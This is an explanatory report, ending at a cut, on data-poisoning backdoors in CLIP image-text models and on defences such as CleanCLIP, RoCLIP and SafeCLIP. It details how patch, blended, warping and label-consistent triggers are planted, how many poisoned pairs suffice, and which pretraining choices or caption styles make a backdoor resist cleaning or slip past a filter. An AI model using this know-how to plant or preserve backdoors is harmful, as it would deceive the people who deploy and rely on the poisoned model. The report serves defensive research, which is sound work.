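# How the pretraining objective of a backdoored CLIP model determines whether clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor

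## CLIP, its training losses, and how a backdoor gets in

CLIP is an image-recognition model that learns from captioned pictures. An attacker can plant a backdoor in it by tampering with the training data. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) found that further training on trusted data can remove the backdoor with almost no drop in accuracy if the original training used only CLIP's standard image-text loss. If the original training also included self-supervised losses, which compare images with images and texts with texts, the same treatment mostly fails or greatly reduces the model's accuracy.

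A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model predict a label the attacker chose, called the target label, for any image containing a small pattern called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other images. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model. Developers collect the training data for models like CLIP from the web with little or no human review, so anyone who can publish captioned images may be able to get some into the training set. Researchers call this data poisoning.

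### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers). A linear map then projects each vector into a shared embedding space, and a normalisation step scales it to length 1. In most of the backdoor experiments, the image encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and the text encoder is a transformer.

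All the vectors have length 1, so the inner product of any two is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training on 400 million image-caption pairs taught the original model to give each image a high similarity to its own caption and a low similarity to other images' captions.

This makes zero-shot classification possible, which means classifying images without training a classifier. To sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard benchmark, the user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a banana", embeds all 1,000 sentences, and gives each photograph the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the photograph's own. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet by using that sentence instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 sentence templates.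 Their best model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

A label in CLIP is only a location in the embedding space, which is convenient for an attacker. If the image encoder places every triggered picture close to the text "a photo of a banana", the model classifies those pictures as bananas.

### The multimodal contrastive loss

The standard CLIP loss is the multimodal contrastive loss, or MMCL. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, where $I_j$ is the $j$-th image and $T_j$ its caption. Write $u_j$ for the normalised embedding of image $I_j$ and $v_j$ for the normalised embedding of caption $T_j$. Then

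$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMCL}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/\tau}} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle u_k, v_j\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, $k$ runs over the whole batch, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that the model learns along with its weights (Radford and colleagues start it at 0.07). A small $\tau$ exaggerates differences between similarities. Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a row of scores into shares that add up to 1. In the first sum, each fraction is the share that an image's own caption gets among all the captions in the batch. In the second, it is the share that a caption's own image gets among all the images.

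A small invented batch shows both the arithmetic and the way in for an attacker. It has three pairs. Two are honest. The third is a photograph of a dog in a garden, with a small patch pasted on and the caption "a photo of a banana". Suppose that early in training the cosine similarities are these:

| Image | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
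| Red bus | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Dog in a garden, with patch | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Let $\tau$ be 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The first row divided by $\tau$ is 5, 1, 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 2.7, so the correct caption has a 0.965 share of their sum and contributes $-\ln 0.965 = 0.036$ to the loss. By the same calculation, the bus row contributes 0.066. The third row divided by $\tau$ is 4, 1, 1, and the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7. The banana caption has a share of 0.045, which contributes 3.095.

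The columns give three more terms. Two images show dogs, so the beach caption's partner gets a share of 0.721, which contributes 0.327. The bus caption contributes 0.036. The banana caption's supposed partner gets a share of only 0.212, which contributes 1.551. The six terms add up to 5.11, and dividing by $2N = 6$ gives a loss of 0.85. Random guessing among three would give a loss of $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

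About nine tenths of that loss comes from the poisoned pair, so training can reduce the loss most by fitting that pair. If the image encoder shifts the embedding of the patched dog image until its row is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, the loss of the batch drops to 0.05. The encoder might fit a single such image by memorising the garden, but when hundreds of them show unrelated scenes, the patch is the only visible thing they share, and it predicts the caption perfectly.

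### The self-supervised losses

The unimodal self-supervised loss, or SSL, has the same shape but never compares an image with a text. It needs an altered copy of every item, which researchers call an augmentation. Write $\tilde{u}_j$ for the embedding of the altered copy of image $I_j$ and $\tilde{v}_j$ for that of the altered copy of caption $T_j$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j, \tilde{u}_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle u_j, \tilde{u}_k\rangle/\tau}} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle v_j, \tilde{v}_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle v_j, \tilde{v}_k\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

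The first sum pulls each image towards its own altered copy and away from the altered copies of the other images. The second does the same for captions. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) used this loss. It made the image copies with AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen distortions such as rotations and colour shifts, and the text copies with EDA, which swaps, inserts and deletes words or replaces them with synonyms. For plain CLIP training, Radford and colleagues altered images only by random cropping and had no loss that compared two versions of the same image.

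People add SSL to pretraining because it improves the model. *SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021) added a self-supervised loss to CLIP and raised the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of a mid-sized vision transformer from 37.6% to 42.8%. SLIP applies self-supervision only to images, whereas the formula above also covers texts. It also computes that loss on the output of a projection head, a small network that maps the image features into a separate space, while the formula above acts directly on the embeddings that zero-shot classification uses.

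In this report, a contrastive-only encoder is a CLIP model pretrained with MMCL alone, and a mixed-objective encoder is one pretrained with MMCL plus SSL. Poisoned data can backdoor either kind, because both are trained with the MMCL term, which ties the patch to the word.

### Poisoning the pairs

Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to poison models of this type, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Their attacker can add a small number of examples to the training set but cannot control how the model is trained or later used. Their experiments used a ResNet-50 CLIP and Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images.

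One difficulty they faced does not arise with ordinary classifiers. The loss on a poisoned pair falls whether the image encoder moves the image's embedding towards the caption's or the text encoder moves the caption's embedding towards the image's, but only the first helps the attacker. They therefore used many different captions that all mention the target label, reasoning that it is easier to change the embedding of the triggered image than the embeddings of all those captions.

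When 300 of 3 million images (0.01%) were poisoned and the patch was always in the upper left corner, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time, with no statistically significant drop in zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images. In the resulting model, pairs of triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of natural images. The later paper *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) says that the backdoor alters the geometry of the representation as well as the decision boundaries at the output.

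The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. When Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned examples, the strength of the attack hardly changed as the dataset varied from 50,000 to 3 million examples. With only 75, the attack weakened once the dataset passed a million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

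Bansal and colleagues and Verma and colleagues both built on this design. Their patch attack, which the literature calls BadNet, replaces a small subset $S$ of the training pairs with

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(I_j \circ \mathbf{tg},\; T'_j) : j \in S\}$$

where $\mathbf{tg}$ is the trigger, $\circ$ means pasting it onto the image, and $T'_j$ is a caption that names the target label. The trigger is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels filled with random noise, at a random position. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels it covers about half a percent of the area. The target label is "banana" throughout.

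A person who looked through the data could spot this attack, because the captions are plainly wrong. The label-consistent attack avoids this by using only images whose true captions already mention bananas. The attacker pastes the same patch on them and leaves the captions alone, so every poisoned pair is correctly captioned, but the patch appears with bananas suspiciously often. This attack is somewhat weaker: Bansal and colleagues measured a success rate of 83.58% on undefended contrastive-only encoders, against 99.94% for the patch attack. This is plausibly because a picture of a real banana gives the encoder something other than the patch to match with the caption.

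Bansal and colleagues also tried two triggers that are hard to see. Blended mixes faint noise into the whole image (80% picture, 20% noise), and WaNet warps the image slightly. Both attacks also replace the captions, as the patch attack does.

In the main experiments, the attacker controls 1,500 of 3 million pairs, or 0.05%. Verma and colleagues kept this share when they doubled the dataset, poisoning 3,000 of 6 million pairs. Bansal and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 95.26% with only 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million.

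That last figure does not fit well with the earlier work. Verma and colleagues credit Carlini and Terzis with a success rate of at least 80% from 75 poisons, but Carlini and Terzis did not score their 75-poison runs by success rate. To save computing time they used a z-score, which measures how much more alike two triggered images are than two ordinary ones, relative to the normal spread. With 75 poisons, the z-score was 2.5 when the patch was in a fixed corner. It was close to zero when the patch was at random positions, which Bansal and colleagues used. Carlini and Terzis also used a checkerboard patch, captions taken from the dataset and 30 passes through the data, while Bansal and colleagues used a noise patch, captions like "a photo of a banana" that resemble the test sentences, and 64 passes. Any of these differences might explain the gap, so 75 is a figure for one particular set-up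 and a poor guide to the minimum number of poisons needed in general.

### What the experiments measure

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. Verma and colleagues paste the patch onto every image in ImageNet's validation set and count how many the model labels "banana". Bansal and colleagues exclude images that actually show bananas. This changes the result by at most about 0.1 points, because only 50 of the 50,000 validation images show bananas. Computing the ASR requires the trigger, so researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can measure it, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model cannot.

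Zero-shot accuracy is accuracy on the same validation images without the trigger. Verma and colleagues classify images using the average embedding of 80 sentence templates for each class. They call a model cleaned if its ASR is 5% or lower, and count the cleaning as successful only if zero-shot accuracy also stays about the same.

The third measure is the relative accuracy loss:

$$\frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

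where $A$ is zero-shot accuracy before and after cleaning. A model that falls from 24% to 18% has lost 6 points, which is a relative loss of 25%. The distinction matters here because models trained on only 3 million pairs are weak, with zero-shot accuracies between 16% and 20%. A drop of a few points looks harmless on paper and can still be a large part of what the model could do.

### Cleaning without the trigger

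CleanCLIP is the defence that Bansal and colleagues proposed. The defender takes the finished, backdoored model and trains it further on a small set of image-caption pairs known to be free of poison, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMCL}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}$$

The positive weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms, and both are 1 by default. The usual cleaning set has 100,000 pairs, about 3.3% of the pretraining data. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that the backdoor is a false link between something in images and something in texts, so making the model relearn each modality separately should loosen the link, while the MMCL term keeps the true links in place. This worked well on contrastive-only encoders. But for a mixed-objective encoder, the formula is the sum of losses already used in pretraining, now computed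 on clean data.

The trusted pairs contain no triggered images, so nothing in the cleaning loss directly penalises a model for classifying patched dogs as bananas. A model could score perfectly on the cleaning data with its backdoor intact. Cleaning removes the backdoor, if at all, as a side effect. The weights that respond to the patch also help process ordinary images, so they shift when training adjusts the model to those images. How much the two functions overlap presumably depends on how the model learned the backdoor, so the choice of pretraining loss could affect whether cleaning removes it.

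## The first experiments with self-supervised losses, in fine-tuning and in pretraining

Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on models they had poisoned themselves. They pretrained a ResNet-50 CLIP for 64 epochs (full passes through the data) on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 poisoned pairs, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on 100,000 trusted pairs. The fine-tuning is light, with about 15,600 training steps compared with 1.5 million for pretraining, and a learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) that starts fifty times lower.

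### Three fine-tuning losses compared

They also fine-tuned the same models with each of the two terms of the CleanCLIP loss alone, to find out which one removes the backdoors. All figures are percentages, and the accuracy column is for the model with the patch backdoor.

| Fine-tuning loss | Zero-shot accuracy | ASR, patch | ASR, Blended | ASR, WaNet | ASR, label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
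| No fine-tuning | 19.06 | 99.94 | 99.45 | 99.17 | 83.58 |
| MMCL alone | 18.49 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 70.12 |
| SSL alone | 13.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| MMCL plus SSL (CleanCLIP) | 18.10 | 10.46 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 11.08 |

Fine-tuning with MMCL alone left the patch backdoor almost intact. The model had already trained on this loss for 64 epochs, and the trusted pairs come from the same collection, so the model presumably fits them well from the start. Because the loss has little left to correct, fine-tuning hardly changes the weights, including those that respond to the patch.

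Fine-tuning with the self-supervised loss alone removed the backdoor, but the model lost 32% of its accuracy in relative terms. Bansal and colleagues attribute both effects to the lack of a term tying images to captions, which let the model forget part of the alignment between them, including the false link between the patch and "banana". The attack success rate fell by more than 99%, a much larger relative drop than the one in accuracy, so in an encoder pretrained with only the contrastive loss, the link from the patch to "banana" was far more fragile than the ordinary links from pictures to words.

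The combined loss uses that difference, because the MMCL term repairs only the links that the trusted pairs support. ASR on the patch attack dropped to 10.46%, while accuracy fell by 5% in relative terms.

An ASR of 10.46% means that the model still labels about 5,200 of the 50,000 triggered test images as bananas. By the standard that Verma and colleagues later adopted (ASR of at most 5%), only the WaNet backdoor would count as removed. The settings explain part of this. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs, tried between 8 and 14 learning rates and considered the model after every epoch as a candidate, and they did get contrastive-only encoders below 5% without losing accuracy. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) nevertheless uses Bansal and colleagues' defaults for its CleanCLIP baseline (10 epochs, equal weights and a single learning rate), which may make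 CleanCLIP look weaker than it is.

### What changes the outcome

Bansal and colleagues varied the weight of the SSL term, $\lambda_2$, from 0.5 to 8 on the Blended attack only, holding the MMCL weight at 1. ASR fell steadily as the weight rose, and accuracy hardly changed. For the patch attack, they report an ASR of 7.7% at a weight of 8, which is lower than 10.46% but still above 5%.

In the same set of runs, three models were pretrained with 75, 300 and 1,500 patched pairs, respectively, and all three were cleaned with a weight of 8. Before cleaning, the attack worked almost equally well on all of them, with ASRs of 95.26%, 98.1% and 99.94%. After cleaning, ASR was 2.38%, 3.66% and 7.7%. The ASR of an undefended model is therefore a poor guide to how hard the backdoor is to remove. Once ASR is close to 100%, it can barely rise, but the backdoor may still become harder to remove.

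Cleaning also worked better when poisoned pairs made up a smaller share of the pretraining data. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in every case, the ASR after cleaning was 24.66% for the model pretrained on 500,000 pairs, 10.91% for 1.5 million and 7.7% for 3 million. The paper is inconsistent about which SSL weight these runs used, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Bansal and colleagues attribute the trend to the share of poison, but a model pretrained on fewer pairs also has fewer well-learned correct associations between images and text for the MMCL term to preserve.

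The amount of trusted data made a large but uneven difference. After CleanCLIP, the patch attack's success rate was 53.00% with 10,000 pairs, 50.32% with 50,000 and 10.46% with 100,000. If the number of epochs stayed at the default of 10, the larger sets also meant proportionally more training steps, so the improvement may come as much from longer training as from more varied images. The Blended attack's success rate fell and then rose as the data grew (5.9%, 1.74%, 7.2%), and the main results give 9.8% for what seems to be the same 100,000-pair configuration, so differences of a few points in these experiments are weak evidence.

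Cleaning with trusted pairs from a different collection reduces accuracy more. Bansal and colleagues repeated the cleaning with 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions, another set of captioned web photographs, and reduced the patch ASR to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 19.06% to 15.14%. With MSCOCO, a set of everyday scenes with human-written captions, accuracy fell about as much and the ASR was still 29.31%. They attribute these results to the mismatch between the collections. However, they had also raised the learning rate to 0.0005, the rate used in pretraining, which could by itself greatly reduce accuracy. Whatever the cause, a contrastive-only encoder can lose a fifth of its accuracy when it is cleaned under bad enough conditions.

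The trigger also matters. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Perturb and Recover* (2024), argue that CleanCLIP is biased towards certain triggers and ineffective against structured ones, such as a striped version of the patch. Bansal and colleagues and Verma and colleagues both used patches of random noise, so CleanCLIP's good results on contrastive-only encoders may be partly due to the trigger.

All of these models were weak classifiers, so Bansal and colleagues also tried a strong one, the ResNet-50 CLIP that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs. Because they could not repeat its pretraining with poisoned data, they poisoned the finished model by fine-tuning it for 5 epochs on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of which contained the patch. ASR rose from 0% to 94.6%, and accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%. Cleaning with 250,000 trusted pairs then reduced ASR to 17% and accuracy to 57%.

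This is the closest of their tests to a realistic threat, since anyone can download the public model, poison it and upload it again. It is weaker evidence about backdoors from pretraining, because the attacker's fine-tuning was short, used a small learning rate and came after the model had learned nearly everything else. The 17% result is worse than on the small models, even though one might expect such a backdoor to be easy to remove. Several things could explain this, including the poison's share of the attacker's data (0.3%, six times the usual) and the learning rate used for cleaning (a tenth of the default).

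### The same loss during pretraining

If SSL weakens the link between patch and label, adding it from the start of pretraining might prevent the model from learning the link at all. Bansal and colleagues tested this as an alternative to their own method. They pretrained four encoders on the poisoned data with MMCL plus SSL, one for each attack. One row of the main results reports these mixed-objective encoders, without any fine-tuning.

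| Attack | Accuracy, MMCL | Accuracy, MMCL plus SSL | ASR, MMCL | ASR, MMCL plus SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19.06 | 16.62 | 99.94 | 90.72 |
| Blended | 18.33 | 18.51 | 99.45 | 99.16 |
| WaNet | 18.83 | 16.92 | 99.17 | 88.42 |
| Label-consistent | 19.33 | 18.47 | 83.58 | 0.01 |

The extra loss gave almost no protection against three of the four attacks. The MMCL term still trains the encoder to move a patched picture of a dog towards its banana caption, and the SSL term does little to prevent this because the altered copy of the picture normally contains the patch too. An encoder that puts every patched picture near "banana" can therefore also satisfy much of the SSL term.

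Bansal and colleagues concluded that the model still relies on the false link when the training data contain it, and they counted the method as a failed defence. They report no attempt to clean the models pretrained with a self-supervised loss, although they had three strongly backdoored ones and the code to clean them. Every CleanCLIP result in their paper, including the one on the 400-million-pair model, therefore comes from an encoder pretrained without that loss. Verma and colleagues later found that backdoored encoders pretrained with it resist cleaning.

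In three of the four pairs of runs, accuracy was lower with SSL than without. Verma and colleagues call MMCL plus SSL the stronger objective because it gave them more accurate models, as it had for Mu and colleagues. It was not stronger in that sense for Bansal and colleagues, who trained with batches of only 128 and seem to have run each configuration once, so their lower accuracy could be due to tuning.

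Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) ran nearly the same test at a smaller scale in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, pretraining on 100,000 pairs, of which 150 carried a trigger. The backdoor worked on 49% of triggered images with either plain MMCL or the CleanCLIP loss. Their data also contained a targeted poisoning attack, which uses no trigger and repeats one image with false captions to make the model mislabel it. The additional loss reduced this attack's success rate from 75% to 25%. Perhaps self-supervision makes it harder to move a single image away from its natural neighbours, while a patch gives many unrelated images a common feature that the encoder can use.

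### The label-consistent attack: 0.01% or 88.01%

The last row of the table looks like a success. Adding SSL to pretraining cut the ASR of the label-consistent attack from 83.58% to 0.01%, or about five images in the whole test set. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would produce "banana" ten times as often, so the backdoor was absent from this encoder.

One possible reason is that the patched pictures in this attack normally show real bananas, so the patch is only a shortcut to recognising them. If SSL helps the encoder recognise bananas, the shortcut adds little.

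But Verma and colleagues also ran a label-consistent attack on a mixed-objective encoder, with the same kind of noise patch and the same target, and report an ASR of 88.01%. That is higher than the figure Bansal and colleagues got without any SSL. Both groups used a ResNet-50, 64 epochs and, for this combination of losses, batches of 128 pairs. There are several differences between the set-ups:

- Verma and colleagues started pretraining from scratch at a learning rate of 0.001, twice the 0.0005 that Bansal and colleagues used.
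- They trained on two datasets, of 3 and 6 million pairs, and put 3,000 patched pairs in the larger one for their patch attack. If the 88.01% comes from the larger dataset and the attack grew in the same way, the encoder trained on twice as many patched bananas. Carlini and Terzis had found that the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share.
- For their patch-attack comparison they deliberately chose models with similar starting accuracies, and they may have done the same here. A backdoor might be strong at one point in training and weaker at another.
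- Chance also plays a part in any single run, through the random starting weights, the choice of banana pictures and the order of the data.

The learning rate is probably the best explanation for the gap, because the gap also appears with the ordinary patch attack. On that attack, Bansal and colleagues' mixed-objective encoder had an ASR of 90.72%, while those that Verma and colleagues trained from scratch exceeded 99%. Something in the later set-up made mixed-objective training from scratch pick up triggers more reliably. A higher learning rate could do that, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing the rate alone.

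The label-consistent attack is also unreliable on contrastive-only encoders. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) measured an ASR of 58.3% on Conceptual Captions, 71.6% on MSCOCO and 28.6% on Visual Genome with 0.15% of the data poisoned. It reports that the attack does not work on CLIP at lower poisoning rates, whereas Bansal and colleagues got 83.58% from 0.05%. A small change in training could therefore determine whether the attack succeeds. That makes the 0.01% result more believable for a single run, but weaker evidence of a general property of self-supervised pretraining. An error in the evaluation could also produce the same figure, and there is no way to rule that out without repeating the experiment.

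### Keeping the poison away from the image-text loss

The two papers mentioned above, both by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, propose RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, methods for pretraining safely on data that may contain poison. Both methods try to stop the image-text loss from repeatedly pulling a poisoned image towards its own caption.

RoCLIP does this without a self-supervised loss. It keeps a changing pool of random captions, about 2% the size of the dataset. Every third epoch, or every second if poisoning is heavy, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own caption. An image of a dog with the backdoor patch is then likely to get a caption about a dog. In the other epochs, RoCLIP trains with ordinary MMCL on altered copies of the images and captions. In their main test on a million pairs, Yang and colleagues reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78%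 to 0%.

In RoCLIP, altered copies alone were enough to nearly eliminate the backdoor. In a test on 100,000 pairs, 90 of them backdoored, using the alterations without the caption pool cut attack success from 42.3% to 0.33%. Pretraining with the CleanCLIP loss, which also uses altered copies, left success at 49%. The two tests used different amounts of poison, but the gap is large. In the CleanCLIP loss, the altered copies enter only the SSL term, and the MMCL term still matches the original patched image with its banana caption. In the RoCLIP test, the image-text loss itself received the altered images. The alterations broke up the pairing that teaches the backdoor, because the patch was always in the top left corner, where a random crop will often remove it, and blurring or a change of colour would make it less consistent.

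SafeCLIP, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, starts with five epochs of self-supervised losses on images and captions separately, without an image-text loss. During this warm-up, the patched dog moves towards other dogs, and its caption moves towards other captions about bananas. SafeCLIP then makes one pass over all pairs with the ordinary image-text loss at a very low learning rate (0.000005). This pass is enough to align large groups, such as dog pictures and dog captions, but not a few mismatched pairs, so the patched dog and its banana caption remain far apart.

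At this point SafeCLIP measures the cosine similarity between the image and text in every pair and fits a mixture of two bell curves to the results. It puts a pair in the safe set if the pair's probability of belonging to the higher-similarity curve is above 0.9, and in the risky set otherwise. For the rest of pretraining, it applies the image-text loss to altered copies of the safe pairs and only the self-supervised losses to the risky pairs. After each epoch it sorts the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

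On the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, this reduced ASR from 100% to 0% for the patch attack, from 96% to 0% for WaNet and from 58.3% to 0% for the label-consistent attack. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for an undefended model. The version of RoCLIP for heavy poisoning scored 5.8% in the same comparison.

Small changes to the warm-up schedule can let much more poisoned data into the safe set. Yang and colleagues varied the warm-up on data with targeted poisoning and measured the share of poisoned examples that ended up in the safe set. With five epochs of self-supervision and one gentle image-text pass, the share was 0.09%. With no image-text pass it was 12.28%, because images and captions were not yet aligned at all and their similarities meant little. With two passes it was 6.8%, because the model had begun to associate the poisoned images with their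 captions during the second pass.

A filter also has to catch nearly all the patched pairs. Bansal and colleagues had tried a different filter, adapted from Anti-Backdoor Learning, that flagged 64.66% of the 1,500 patched pairs for unlearning. The roughly 530 it missed were enough to keep ASR at 99.89%.

The same kind of loss had opposite effects on poisoned data. Bansal and colleagues applied the self-supervised and image-text losses together to every pair throughout training, and the backdoor survived. In SafeCLIP, the self-supervised losses come before the image-text loss, and most poisoned pairs never get the image-text loss at full strength. Yang and colleagues consider plain self-supervision risky when there is a lot of poison, because pictures with the same patch can form a tight cluster, which an image-text loss can then attach to the target label. To prevent this, SafeCLIP compares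 each altered picture with the original's nearest neighbour in a random pool instead of with the original. Without that change, targeted poisoning succeeded on 12.5% to 25% of the chosen images, which is only two to four of the 16 images in each test.

They go further and write that using the CleanCLIP loss in pretraining increases ASR, citing the RoCLIP experiments. In those experiments, however, ASR was 49% with and without SSL, and in Bansal and colleagues' runs it fell slightly. The clustering argument may still be right about where patched images end up, but ASR after pretraining does not show it.

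There is also reason to doubt that SafeCLIP works entirely as described. Its filter depends on poisoned pairs having low similarity early in training, but Bansal and colleagues found that during plain MMCL pretraining, similarity rose much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones. Their poisoned captions were nearly identical sentences such as "a photo of a banana". Yang and colleagues took varied captions from the dataset, which are presumably harder to learn, but an attacker could choose the easier kind.

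The label-consistent attack should also be hard for the filter to detect, because a patched banana with a banana caption is a correct pair. In a test of this attack on a million pairs, 94.5% of the backdoored images landed in the risky set after the warm-up, but so did about 89% of all pairs with the same threshold on the same dataset. The filter can hardly explain the 0% ASR on its own, and the altered copies are probably responsible for much of it, as they were in RoCLIP.

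Both methods help only someone who controls pretraining. A person who downloads a finished model has to clean it afterwards. If some poison got past SafeCLIP's filter, the backdoor would be in an encoder trained with self-supervised losses from the first step.

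## The controlled comparison of two pretraining objectives

Verma and colleagues tried to clean backdoored mixed-objective encoders, which Bansal and colleagues had not done. They pretrained CLIP models on the same poisoned data with either MMCL alone or MMCL plus SSL, cleaned both kinds with CleanCLIP, and compared how much accuracy each kept once its ASR had fallen to 5%.

The finding dates from November 2023. A short version of the paper, *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, appeared that year at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Its abstract already states that CleanCLIP fails on two datasets when the pretraining objective changes. Verma and colleagues posted their last revision in January 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper that year. The revised paper also covers a stronger starting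 model, a different image encoder and a different attack.

### Two objectives on the same poisoned data

The smaller dataset, CC3M, is Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million pairs. The larger one, CC6M, has 6 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, which was as many as the researchers' computers could handle. Verma and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of each dataset with the patch attack.

They wrote each false caption by inserting "banana" into one of CLIP's 80 sentence templates, chosen at random. For example, a picture of a Chinook helicopter in a war museum got the caption "a drawing of a banana". The attack therefore trains the model on the same sentences that the test uses. This helps the attacker, but it applies to both kinds of encoder.

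They trained one encoder from scratch for each objective on each dataset, for up to 64 epochs at a starting learning rate of 0.001. To clean an encoder, they fine-tuned it on 100,000 trusted pairs for 20 epochs with the CleanCLIP loss, weighting its two terms equally. This took the same number of training steps as Bansal and colleagues' cleaning runs, which used half as many epochs and half the batch size.

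What Verma and colleagues added was a search. They repeated the cleaning from the same starting point with many learning rates and measured accuracy and ASR after every epoch, so each learning rate produced 20 candidate models. Write $A(\eta, e)$ for the zero-shot accuracy after epoch $e$ at learning rate $\eta$. The result they report for an encoder is

$$A_{\text{after}} = \max_{\eta,\,e}\,\{A(\eta,e) : \text{ASR}(\eta,e)\le 5\%\}$$

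They discard every candidate with an ASR above 5% and keep the most accurate of the rest. This rule favors CleanCLIP, because a real defender cannot use the ASR to pick a learning rate or a stopping point. If cleaning fails under this rule, it would also fail for someone who has only the downloaded model.

Trying more learning rates can only improve the best result found, so the number tried on each encoder matters. The 2023 preprint mentions up to 8 in some experiments and 14 in others, but the 2025 appendix lists more. On CC3M, both encoders were tested with the same 13 rates, from 0.00001 to 0.004, which gives 260 candidates each. On CC6M, the contrastive-only encoder was tested with 12 rates and the mixed-objective encoder with 23, which gives 240 and 460 candidates. The 23 rates include all but one of the 12 and extend to 0.003, a hundred times the highest rate tried on the contrastive-only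 encoder. Too narrow a search is therefore unlikely to explain why the mixed-objective encoder was hard to clean.

### What cleaning cost in accuracy

All figures in this table are percentages.

| Dataset | Pretraining loss | ASR before | Accuracy before | Best accuracy with ASR of at most 5% | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | MMCL | 99.88 | 16.00 | 16.49 | +3 |
| CC3M | MMCL plus SSL | 99.03 | 17.04 | 14.16 | −17 |
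| CC6M | MMCL | 99.98 | 23.76 | 24.04 | +1 |
| CC6M | MMCL plus SSL | 99.45 | 23.86 | 13.05 | −45 |

CleanCLIP met the criterion for success on both contrastive-only encoders. The small gains in accuracy are best read as no loss, because an accuracy of about 24% measured on 50,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, and each figure is the best of a few hundred candidates. With a well-chosen learning rate and epoch, CleanCLIP can therefore remove this backdoor from a contrastive-only ResNet-50 without reducing accuracy.

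Cleaning made both mixed-objective encoders less accurate. The accuracy of the encoder trained on CC3M fell from 17.04% to 14.16%, a relative loss of 16.9%, although Verma and colleagues give it as about 20%. The accuracy of the encoder trained on CC6M fell from 23.86% to 13.05%, a relative loss of 45.3%, which means it recognised about 5,400 fewer of the 50,000 test images. The CC6M encoder had been almost 7 points more accurate than the CC3M encoder before cleaning, but was about 1 point less accurate afterwards.

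It isn't clear why the loss was so much larger on CC6M. The number of poisoned pairs doubled along with the dataset, and Carlini and Terzis had found that the number matters more than the share. The trusted set also stayed at 100,000 pairs, so it fell from 3.3% to 1.7% of the pretraining data. But the same changes didn't harm the contrastive-only encoder, so they can matter only in combination with the other pretraining objective. The 45% figure also depends on how long the cleaning lasts. When Verma and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder for up to 100 epochs, the loss shrank to 24%.

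They also fine-tuned all four encoders with each term of the CleanCLIP loss, MMCL and SSL, separately. Neither term alone worked on either kind of encoder. In the earlier experiments, MMCL alone had barely weakened the backdoor. Across this wider range of learning rates, either term alone could lower the ASR, but accuracy also dropped sharply. Contrastive-only encoders therefore need both terms, and even both together were not enough for mixed-objective encoders.

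### Other differences between the encoders

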